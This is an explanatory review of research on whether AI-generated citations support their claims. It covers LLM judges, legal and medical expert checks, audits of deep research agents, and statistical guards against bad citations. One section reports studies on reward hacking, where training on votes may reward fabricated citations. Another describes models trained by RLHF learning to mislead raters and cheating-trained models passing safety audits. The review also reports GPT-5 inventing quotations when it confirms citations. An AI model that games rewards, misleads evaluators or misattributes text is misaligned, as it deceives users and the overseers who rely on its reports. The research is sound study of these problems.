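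Replacing voters with language models makes this worse if the models can't open the sources. Hou and colleagues tested four LLM judges by altering reference lists in ResearchQA while leaving the answers unchanged. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a paper cannot have come out in the future. Training an AI system to win over these judges would reward tidy references but give little reward for links that lead to the right pages.

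Hou and colleagues suggest giving voters explicit criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passage, and giving LLM judges access to the documents. In the calculation above, such tools would raise *p* by making citations easier to check.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether fabricated citations are an example. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to invent them. A competing explanation is that models invent references because they can't recall real ones.

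The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve open-weight models answered them without a search tool. The models came from three families, with four versions of each saved at successive stages of training. The first version was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The later ones had also gone through *post-training*, which begins with imitating example answers and then uses preferences or rewards. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before running any models. Software and an LLM judge with web search checked whether the citations existed.

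Asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Among base models, the share fell from 9% to 1%, partly because they often cited nothing despite the request. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share for post-trained models only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

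Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply on questions with well-known sources as on questions with obscure ones, and adding three more models did not change that result. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest for obscure sources, which exist but are hard to recall, because models should be especially likely to invent references there. On those questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 5% for base models to 57% after the last stage of post-training.

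Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions. A model that follows an instruction to "cite two sources" but can't look anything up will invent them, even if training never rewarded fake citations.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that votes or rewards were the main cause of the rise in fabrication. If they were, one would expect more of the rise to come in the later stages of post-training. Most of it had happened by the end of the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training added less, and the last stage added nothing measurable. The example answers could still have taught the models to produce well-referenced text, perhaps because the people or models that wrote them had learned what readers like.

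Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations, so nearly all of the preference came from citation count. This shows that a careless reward could favour models that fabricate more, but not that real rewards do, because Naboulsi trained the judge on outputs from AI models, half of them post-trained, and not on people's votes.

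The fabrication rates are rough. In a sample of 150 citations that only Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process found 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it called fabricated really were. The study also provides little evidence about real works that don't support the claims they are cited for. The judge had a label for such works but never used it. In a system with web search, the equivalent behaviour would be citing real pages that don't support the text, and testing for that would require checking the text against the pages.

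To settle the question, researchers would need to change the reward. They could train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one based on votes from people who had to open the sources and the other based on votes from people who saw only the answers. They could then compare how often each copy's citations support its claims.

### Training that misleads raters

If training on votes favours answers that look right, it could also make the remaining errors harder to find. The closest earlier result that Naboulsi cites is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Naboulsi reports that Wen and colleagues found such models learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained them to. A detector built to recognise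 deliberately misleading models did not work on these models.

Naboulsi also describes later work by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because a model could score highly on them by cheating. The model went on to misbehave in situations very different from those tasks. Yet it looked as well behaved overall in an automated audit and many standard safety tests as it had before the training. Qi and colleagues set out to produce this behaviour, so their result does not show how often ordinary training causes it.

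Qi and colleagues did not study citations, and Naboulsi cites Wen and colleagues for the general effect on evaluators. If the same effect occurs with citations, asking people to check more often will help less than expected. In the calculation above, voters who checked 10% of citations and recognised every bad one could deter a system if the penalty was more than nine times the reward. If training made bad citations more convincing, and voters recognised only half of the bad ones they checked, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the reward.

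## Lawyers and physicians checking citations in their own fields

Ordinary readers rarely open the sources behind an AI answer, and many could not judge a court opinion or a clinical guideline if they did. Lawyers and physicians are trained to judge such sources in their own fields. American lawyers also have a professional duty to check, before filing a document, that each case they cite supports their point. If expertise makes it easy to tell whether a source supports a claim, experts should agree with one another and catch errors that language models miss. Few studies have tested this, partly because experts' time is expensive.

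### Invented cases and misused cases

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Such filings have since become more common. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, by lawyers and by people representing themselves. A reader who knows almost no law can catch an invented case by searching for it in a good legal database.

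That search does not catch a real case cited for something it does not say. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives an example from a court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, at page 322. The case exists and begins on page 309 of volume 217, as cited. But the filing quotes the opinion as saying that "the duty to supervise is nondelegable", and those words are not in it. To find the error, someone has to open the opinion and look for the words. The quotation also sounds right, because it reflects general principles discussed in the *Zubulake* opinions. Lawyers also often argue by analogy, so a case can be relevant without stating the rule it is cited for.

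Searching legal databases did not at first stop AI tools from hallucinating. Magesh and Surani (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although providers had advertised hallucination-free citations.

### How Verma made the errors

Verma took citations from court opinions and from briefs, the documents in which lawyers argue for a result. He kept only those that offer a case as direct support for a legal rule, about 70% of the citations in each collection. He used the unaltered citations as valid examples and created invalid ones at three levels of difficulty. The easiest to catch replace the case with one from an unrelated document. Harder ones substitute a case on related law cited earlier in the same opinion. Verma could not create this kind of error for the briefs, because they came without their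 earlier paragraphs. The hardest keep the right case but change the page, for example from 105 to 112.

In practice, a wrong page number may be a typo in a citation to a case that does support the lawyer's point. The errors in Verma's test show whether a checker reads the cited page or only recognises its subject. He does not claim that they resemble the errors AI systems make.

### What the three legal analysts agreed on

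Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to check whether the altered citations were really bad. Each analyst judged 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended labels. In each collection, ten of the 23 were the same for all three analysts.

| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| All three analysts agreed (10 citations) | 90% | 80% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 | −0.07 |
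| Average match with the intended labels | 88% | 84% |
| Match for each analyst | 96%, 92%, 77% | 92%, 91%, 70% |

Kappa is below zero despite 80% agreement because nearly all the votes went to one verdict. These figures are possible only if 28 of the 30 votes on briefs were for one verdict and the two dissenting votes were on different citations. Pairs of analysts then agreed 86.7% of the time, slightly less than the 87.6% expected if they had voted at random in the same proportions. Verma prefers Gwet's AC1, which uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement (12% here) when one label dominates, and gives 0.85.

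Neither number shows whether the analysts could tell good citations in briefs from bad ones. Most of the ten were altered, so the most common verdict was almost certainly "not on point". Analysts who tended to reject everything would have voted much like analysts who correctly spotted the bad citations. It is also unclear which errors they saw, because the paper's appendix lists seven of the ten as related-case errors, a kind Verma could not make for briefs.

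The sample is too small to settle much. If all three analysts agree on eight citations out of ten, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. One person also moves the averages a lot. The third analyst departed from the intended label on seven of the 23 citations from briefs, and the paper does not explain why. That analyst may have been careless, applied a different standard, or been right. The intended labels assume that the original authors cited correctly, but lawyers make mistakes. An AI agent that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built to check citations found more than ten human errors in briefs from before 2022. An intended label can also be wrong when an incorrect page supports the claim by chance.

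The check makes it likely that most of the altered citations were bad, but it does not show how often lawyers would catch a wrong page.

### Right topic, wrong page

Verma then tested fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from early 2026. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case and 74% to 93% of those to a related case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests they did better on briefs because briefs make narrower claims, which conflict more clearly with a wrong page, but he did not test this. The figures for briefs are also based on fewer citations, since only 145 gave a page, compared with 1,074 in court opinions.

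The models often wrongly treated a source on the same topic as support for a claim. One passage quotes a court as saying that a doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation, wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar, and gave a quotation that is not on page 371.

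In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation attributed text to the page that the page did not contain. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. Many of these errors can be caught without legal judgment. When the passage contained a direct quotation and GPT-5 accepted the wrong page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have flagged the error.

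The models' results cannot be compared directly with the analysts' 88% and 84%. Those averages cover valid citations and all kinds of error, while the 37% to 61% covers only wrong pages. The analysts also received the full text of the cited case, while the models received only the cited page when the citation gave one. The models therefore had much less to read, and an analyst could find the right passage a few pages away and reasonably accept the citation, since the instructions asked whether the cited *authority* supported the claim. But a single page may cut off the start of an argument, which could explain some of the valid citations that the models rejected.

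### What a stricter prompt gained and cost

Verma wrote a second prompt that told the models to check whether quoted words appear on the page, and whether this page supports the specific claim. It also told them not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless they could find the words or a close paraphrase. These are the results for five of the models on court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught: basic prompt | Wrong pages caught: strict prompt | Valid citations rejected: basic prompt | Valid citations rejected: strict prompt |
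|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 78% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60% | 73% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 68% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 52% | 4% | 5% |

The strict prompt raised the share of wrong pages caught in all fourteen configurations, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and by 7 to 36 in briefs. It also raised the share of valid citations rejected, by 1 to 25 points. On court opinions, the first increase was larger than the second for every configuration except Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most became at least a little better at telling wrong pages from valid citations. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective therefore seems too harsh.

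The strict prompt can still create a lot of extra checking if wrong pages are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations have a wrong page. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch 37 of them instead of 30, but it would also reject 185 valid citations instead of 124. A lawyer would have to reread 61 more good citations to find seven more bad ones. By contrast, adding extended reasoning to the basic prompt raised GPT-5.4's catch rate on court opinions from 49% to 60% and slightly lowered the share of valid citations it rejected.

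Verma also tested a subtler error on a few dozen citations, replacing the cited case with one that the cited case discusses only to criticise it or to explain why it does not apply. With the basic prompt, the models detected 68% to 100% of these substitutions, a higher share than for wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma suggests that such errors may be harder to detect than wrong pages.

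Checkers that can search still miss many wrong page numbers. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson let GPT-5 look up and read cases, it found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. This is partly because free legal databases often lack page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions that the AI agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A lawyer without a subscription would face the same obstacle, however well they knew the law. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error that the researchers had planted.

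### SourceCheckup and its three physicians

In medicine, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with the model judge in SourceCheckup, an automatic method for checking sources. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint; the final version appeared in 2025. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the physicians' reference site UpToDate and Reddit's forum r/AskDocs. Five AI systems answered them with sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and judged whether the sources supported each one.

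Some systems placed a link after each statement and others listed their links at the end, so the researchers could not always tell which source belonged to which statement. They checked each statement against every source in the same answer and counted it as supported if at least one source supported it. A statement could therefore pass even if its citation was in the wrong place. The rule can also be too strict, because a statement fails when two sources support it together but neither does alone.

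| System | Working links | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search nearly eliminated broken links, yet 31% of statements remained unsupported. Some of these had no citation rather than a misleading one, because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. About 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with about 30% for the more open-ended Reddit questions.

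Three US physicians judged 284 of the pairs. On average, two physicians agreed 85.2% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs as well as experts at this task. But a majority verdict is easier to agree with than one physician's verdict because it contains fewer individual mistakes, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4 with each physician separately. GPT-4 agreed with the three physicians 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, or 84.7% on average, which is about as often as they agreed with one another.

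These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The physicians may also have seen GPT-4's verdicts, since according to the preprint's methods section they scored whether GPT-4's decisions were correct. At TREC, assessors agreed with a model's label more often when they saw it.

Physicians also reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and confirmed 105 of the verdicts. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many unsupported statements the judge wrongly approved, because nobody drew a matching sample of approved statements.

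Model judges do not always match experts this well. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports and agreed with a model judge only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model approved a claim that the researcher had rejected. Agreement rose to 75% after excluding one system's claims, which were often hard to interpret, so unclear writing accounted for some of the disagreement.

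### Quotes that leave out a detail

Newer models rarely need to invent a medical source when they have the right documents, but their evidence can still be incomplete. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asked them to back every claim with a word-for-word quote, so a clinician could check it on the spot. A model judge then decided whether the quotes supported every detail of each claim.

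Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% full support, and GPT-5-mini did best at 78.3%. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's remaining quotes supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of its claims had a basis in the guidelines that its chosen quotes did not fully show.

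A clinician who knows the guideline might fill in the missing detail from memory and approve the quote. A clinician unfamiliar with the guideline would have to open it, which the quote was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues did not test how clinicians react to such quotes.

### Judging support, truth and trustworthiness

Wu and colleagues chose to measure support because even medical experts may disagree about whether a claim is true. The later study *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) bears this out. In it, 18 medical experts judged answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and two of them judged each item in a sample. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement but 0.51 on whether a statement was correct. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to differences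 in clinicians' knowledge and experience. The 0.76 probably overstates agreement on *full* support, because the researchers merged full and partial support, which raters often find hardest to tell apart.

Experts help most in judging whether a source deserves trust, which most support studies leave out. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 experts from 32 fields, each with training and at least three years' work experience, judged AI answers to questions they had written themselves. The systems, all from 2023, included GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The experts found incomplete support for about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law. They also rated the sources behind about 51% of medical claims as less than fully reliable. For example, one system's answer to a question about breast cancer cited a blog comment as evidence.

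Only one expert judged each answer, so we can't tell from the data how often two experts in the same field would agree. The researchers reviewed labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew, and for most types of label they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time. The experts were often unsure whether a claim was true, and called just over half of the claims definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that truth is hard to judge confidently in a short time.

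Experts can also mark a claim as supported when they have filled a gap in the source from their own knowledge. In *ExpertQA*, one claim was that baking soda or calcium carbonate will raise the pH of acidic water. The source says that alkalis raise pH and names baking soda, but not calcium carbonate. The expert marked the claim as completely supported, while an automatic checker rejected it. Calcium carbonate is an alkali, so the claim is correct, but a reader who doesn't know this cannot confirm it from the source. An expert's verdict of "supported" may therefore mean that the source is enough for another expert.

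The same habit could lead experts to approve a citation that doesn't support a claim because they already know the claim is true. Thakur and colleagues suspected that TREC assessors did this when judging claims about Taylor Swift, and a specialist knows far more about their own field. None of these studies tested for this by giving experts true claims with irrelevant sources.

Physicians' accounts suggest that they often check AI answers in ways that would miss a citation that doesn't support its claim. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians described relying on personal knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer and asking further questions. Some also looked at which sources the system had cited and how reliable they were. These checks can catch a false claim or an untrustworthy website,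 but they don't show whether the cited page supports the claim. When GPT-4 answered *ExpertQA*'s questions without searching, it cited plausible websites, such as that of the US National Institutes of Health for medical claims, but more than 60% of the time the content of the cited pages did not match the claims at all.

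## Deep research reports of 2026: one set of citations, several verdicts

Having experts check citations is slow and expensive even for short answers, and AI systems now write much longer texts. *Deep research agents* search the web many times and then write a report with citations throughout. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's agent at the time averaged 111 supported citations per report. Slobodkin and colleagues measured a checking time of 59 seconds per sentence for whole documents. At that rate, one person would need almost two hours to check those 111 citations, and about 180 hours for 100 such reports. Researchers therefore use language models to check citations, and the share of bad citations they report depends heavily on the model they choose.

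### PwC's audit of 14 models

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as deep research agents. The researchers work at the consulting firm PwC. They gave each model web search and research questions from two existing test sets, one of them Du and colleagues'. Their instructions fixed the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Each report then went through five automatic steps:

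1. Software split the report into sentences and matched them with citations, using the formatting marks for links and footnotes.
2. The software downloaded each cited page.
3. It recorded whether the link returned readable content.
4. An LLM judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence.
5. An LLM judge decided whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

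Onweller and colleagues call the result of step 5 "factual accuracy", but it measures support, because the judge compares the sentence only with the cited page.

| Model | Working links | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
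| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

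For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the support test. A reader who clicks on a citation will usually find a relevant page, and may not check whether it supports the claim. LLM judges made a similar mistake when Verma tested them on legal citations with wrong page numbers.

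The other three models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a cited report, and their scores may rest on very few reports. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 questions, but five of the 14 success rates they give, such as 83.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are impossible with 130 attempts. All 14 are possible with 30. If each model attempted only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's 16.7% success rate means its scores come from five reports.

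### Scoring rules that may have lowered the scores

For the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support test, so it is unclear whether one applied. If so, the limit could explain much of the gap between the two scores, because the start of a page usually shows its topic but often doesn't include the specific figure a report cites. Goo and colleagues warn that showing a checker only the start of a passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

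**Which sentences a citation covers.** When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. For example, a report on the invented Harrow Mill footbridge might read: "The footbridge opened in May 1931. Local people had campaigned for it for years. Ada Quill designed it." The only citation, to the history society's page, comes after the last sentence. The page doesn't mention a campaign, so the report scores two out of three. In the 2023 audit, the same text would have scored full marks for citation precision but lower recall, because two sentences have no citation. PwC's score therefore counts missing citations and bad ones together.

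The rule is reasonable when one source covers several sentences, which is common in AI-written text. But an agent can also lose a citation while assembling its report. In the system examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), several sub-agents write research notes, each with its own numbered list of sources, and a writer combines them. If the writer drops a source number from one sentence, PwC's rule would assign that sentence the next citation in the passage, which may come from a different note.

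The software also paired each sentence with one source at a time, so PwC's judge would probably fail both citations in the sentence about cycling. The 2023 audit accepted that sentence because the two pages together cover it. The judge received each sentence without the rest of the report, so it may have lacked the context to identify what "this figure" or "the second study" referred to.

PwC's judge gave a citation 1 if the page supported the facts or was consistent with them, and 0 if the page contradicted them, did not contain them or left the judge uncertain. It had no label for partial support. A judge prompt in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) instead counts a statement as supported if its facts appear "entirely or partially" in the source, and marks it "unknown" if the page failed to load. If an answer says that the flood of 1968 destroyed the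 bridge, which reopened in 1970, and the history page confirms the flood and the reopening but not the destruction, the statement would pass under this prompt and probably fail under PwC's.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted the support judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They do not name the model behind the judge or say how often the reviewers agreed with it, so readers can't tell whether it was too strict.

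*GANDR* (2026) describes a system for answering legal questions. Two people labelled 148 claims without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that people found fault with, and people agreed with 80% of its warnings. But the checker and the annotators chose the same label (supported, partial, unsupported or miscited) only 46% of the time, for a kappa of 0.28. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, reports a correlation of 0.62 between an LLM judge's verdicts on support and human labels.

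Du and colleagues' results also suggest that PwC's checker was strict. Their checker found that 78% to 90% of the citations from four deep research agents of 2025 were supported. It seems unlikely that most of the newer models in PwC's audit are so much worse at citing, especially since some of the questions came from the same set. But the two studies tested different agents, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the difference in checkers.

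The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their scores, as it was with GPT-4o at TREC, provided the judge made similar mistakes on every model's reports. A model that usually puts one citation at the end of each paragraph would lose more points under PwC's rules than one that cites after every sentence.

### Does more searching lead to worse citations?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning actions such as running a search. They did this for two models and measured the share of citations that passed the support test:

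| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average of 42 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 42% drop. The links still worked and the linked pages were still on topic at every depth. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to handle and more often attached facts to the wrong source when they had more passages to combine.

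Their data also fit a simpler explanation. With two tool calls, a model can report little more than a few plain facts from a page or two. A model with 150 can attempt conclusions that draw on many pages, and a judge who sees one page at a time will tend to reject those. The samples may also have been small. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 tool calls are consistent with a sample of only 49 citations, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

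### Newer models that rarely open their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested several of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since PwC's audit. The agents had not read most of the pages they cited, which is another possible cause of bad citations. When answering 65 research questions, OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, typically of about 585 characters. A snippet can show that a study found an effect but omit that the study was in mice.

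Singha Roy and colleagues measured *smoothing*, which is when a report's conclusion is stronger or broader than its sources justify. They did not measure how often citations support single sentences. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially misleading. On the same 65 questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

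A yes/no check of whether a source supports a claim can easily miss overstatement. One report said that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differ between institutions. The cited sources said that the method helps, but that its performance still gets worse as the differences grow.

On 61 of the questions, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

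These rates also depend on a judge. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or more. The two people gave a conclusion exactly the same score 58% of the time, so some of the disagreement with the judge comes from the difficulty of the task.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers even newer systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. But its judge only looks up claims that could change its verdict on a report, and the study doesn't score these checks separately. It therefore can't show whether GPT-6's citations support its claims better than those of the models PwC tested.

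### Five checkers on the same citations

Goo and colleagues gave the same citations to several checkers, which can show how much a reported rate depends on the checker. The citations came from answers to scientific questions by four open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. The models wrote from fixed sets of passages, using the prompts of two published research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or a bare setup with neither.

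On the 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages mentioned earlier, the five checkers did as follows:

| Checker | Supporting passages accepted (recall) | Other passages rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems | 30% | 96% |
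| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 25% | 97% |

The checkers lower in the table accept fewer bad citations but reject more good ones. The share of citations in the AI-written answers that they marked as unsupported rose in the same order, from about 3% with AttrScore to 14–18% with DeBERTa. A little of that spread comes from the setup, because the 3% is for the bare setup and the two research systems had rates a few points higher with every checker.

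The 300 citations that three of these checkers all judged give a cleaner comparison. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of them as unsupported, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%. Their low agreement on which citations to reject, described earlier, works out at these counts:

| Pair of checkers | Flags from each | Flags in common |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 |
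| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 |

GPT-4o was the stricter checker, yet it approved eight of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged. If the two differed only in strictness, GPT-4o would have flagged all 13. A company that replaced one checker with the other would send its reviewers a largely different list of citations.

Goo and colleagues conclude that rates of unsupported citations can be compared between two studies only if both report using the same checker and procedure. They think much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. That is plausible given the low recall in the first table, but nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so the true rate is unknown.

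The error rates in the first table cannot fill this gap, because they clearly don't apply to the AI-written answers. If GPT-4o had been as strict with these answers as with the labelled pairs, it would have flagged more than half of the 300 citations even if all of them were good, but it flagged only 20. The AI systems had access to the passages when they wrote, so their sentences were probably closer to the passages and easier to match. A checker's error rates should therefore be measured on the kind of text it will check.

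### How a checker's errors change the reported rate

A reported rate of unsupported citations includes the bad citations that the checker catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags. Let *u* be the share of citations that are truly unsupported, *a* the share of good citations that the checker accepts, and *c* the share of bad ones that it catches. Then:

reported rate = *u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *a*)

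Suppose that 5% of 2,000 citations are unsupported, and that a checker accepts 95% of the supported ones and catches 60% of the unsupported ones. It correctly flags 60 of the 100 unsupported citations, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 supported ones. In total it flags 155 citations, or 7.75%, and about 61% of those flags (95 of 155) are wrong.

The same checker can also underestimate the share of unsupported citations. If 40% were unsupported, it would report 27%, because it would miss many bad citations and have fewer good ones to flag by mistake. Its two kinds of error cancel out when about 11% of citations are unsupported.

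If *a* and *c* are known, one can work backwards to the true rate:

*u* = (reported rate − (1 − *a*)) / (*a* + *c* − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0775 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 5%, as it should. But when few citations are bad, the result is very sensitive to *a*. If the checker accepts 93% of good citations instead of 95%, the same reported rate implies that only 1.4% are unsupported. Measuring *a* that precisely would require thousands of human-labelled citations.

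PwC's figures can't be corrected in this way because nobody has published the judge's error rates. Its judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's citations. If it accepted 80% of good citations and caught 90% of bad ones, the true share of bad citations would be 46%. If it accepted only 60% of good ones and caught 95% of bad ones, the true share would be 22%. These error rates are hypothetical but plausible, given how strict some of Goo and colleagues' checkers were.

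### A guard that promises to catch most bad citations

Since no checker is reliable by itself, Goo and colleagues propose choosing how many bad citations one is willing to miss, and then setting the checker's threshold to match. Their guard uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns the scores of an imperfect model into a guarantee. It needs a checker that gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. Setting it up takes four steps:

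1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged to be unsupported.
2. Have the checker score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of bad citations that may slip through, and calculate the rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

With 99 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, *k* = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.42, the guard flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less.

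Adding the score of one new unsupported citation to the 99 others gives 100 scores. If the new citation is of the same sort as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, where the guard flags it. Ties can only increase the chance of a flag, because the guard also flags scores equal to the threshold. This proof holds for any distribution of scores, even if the checker is poor.

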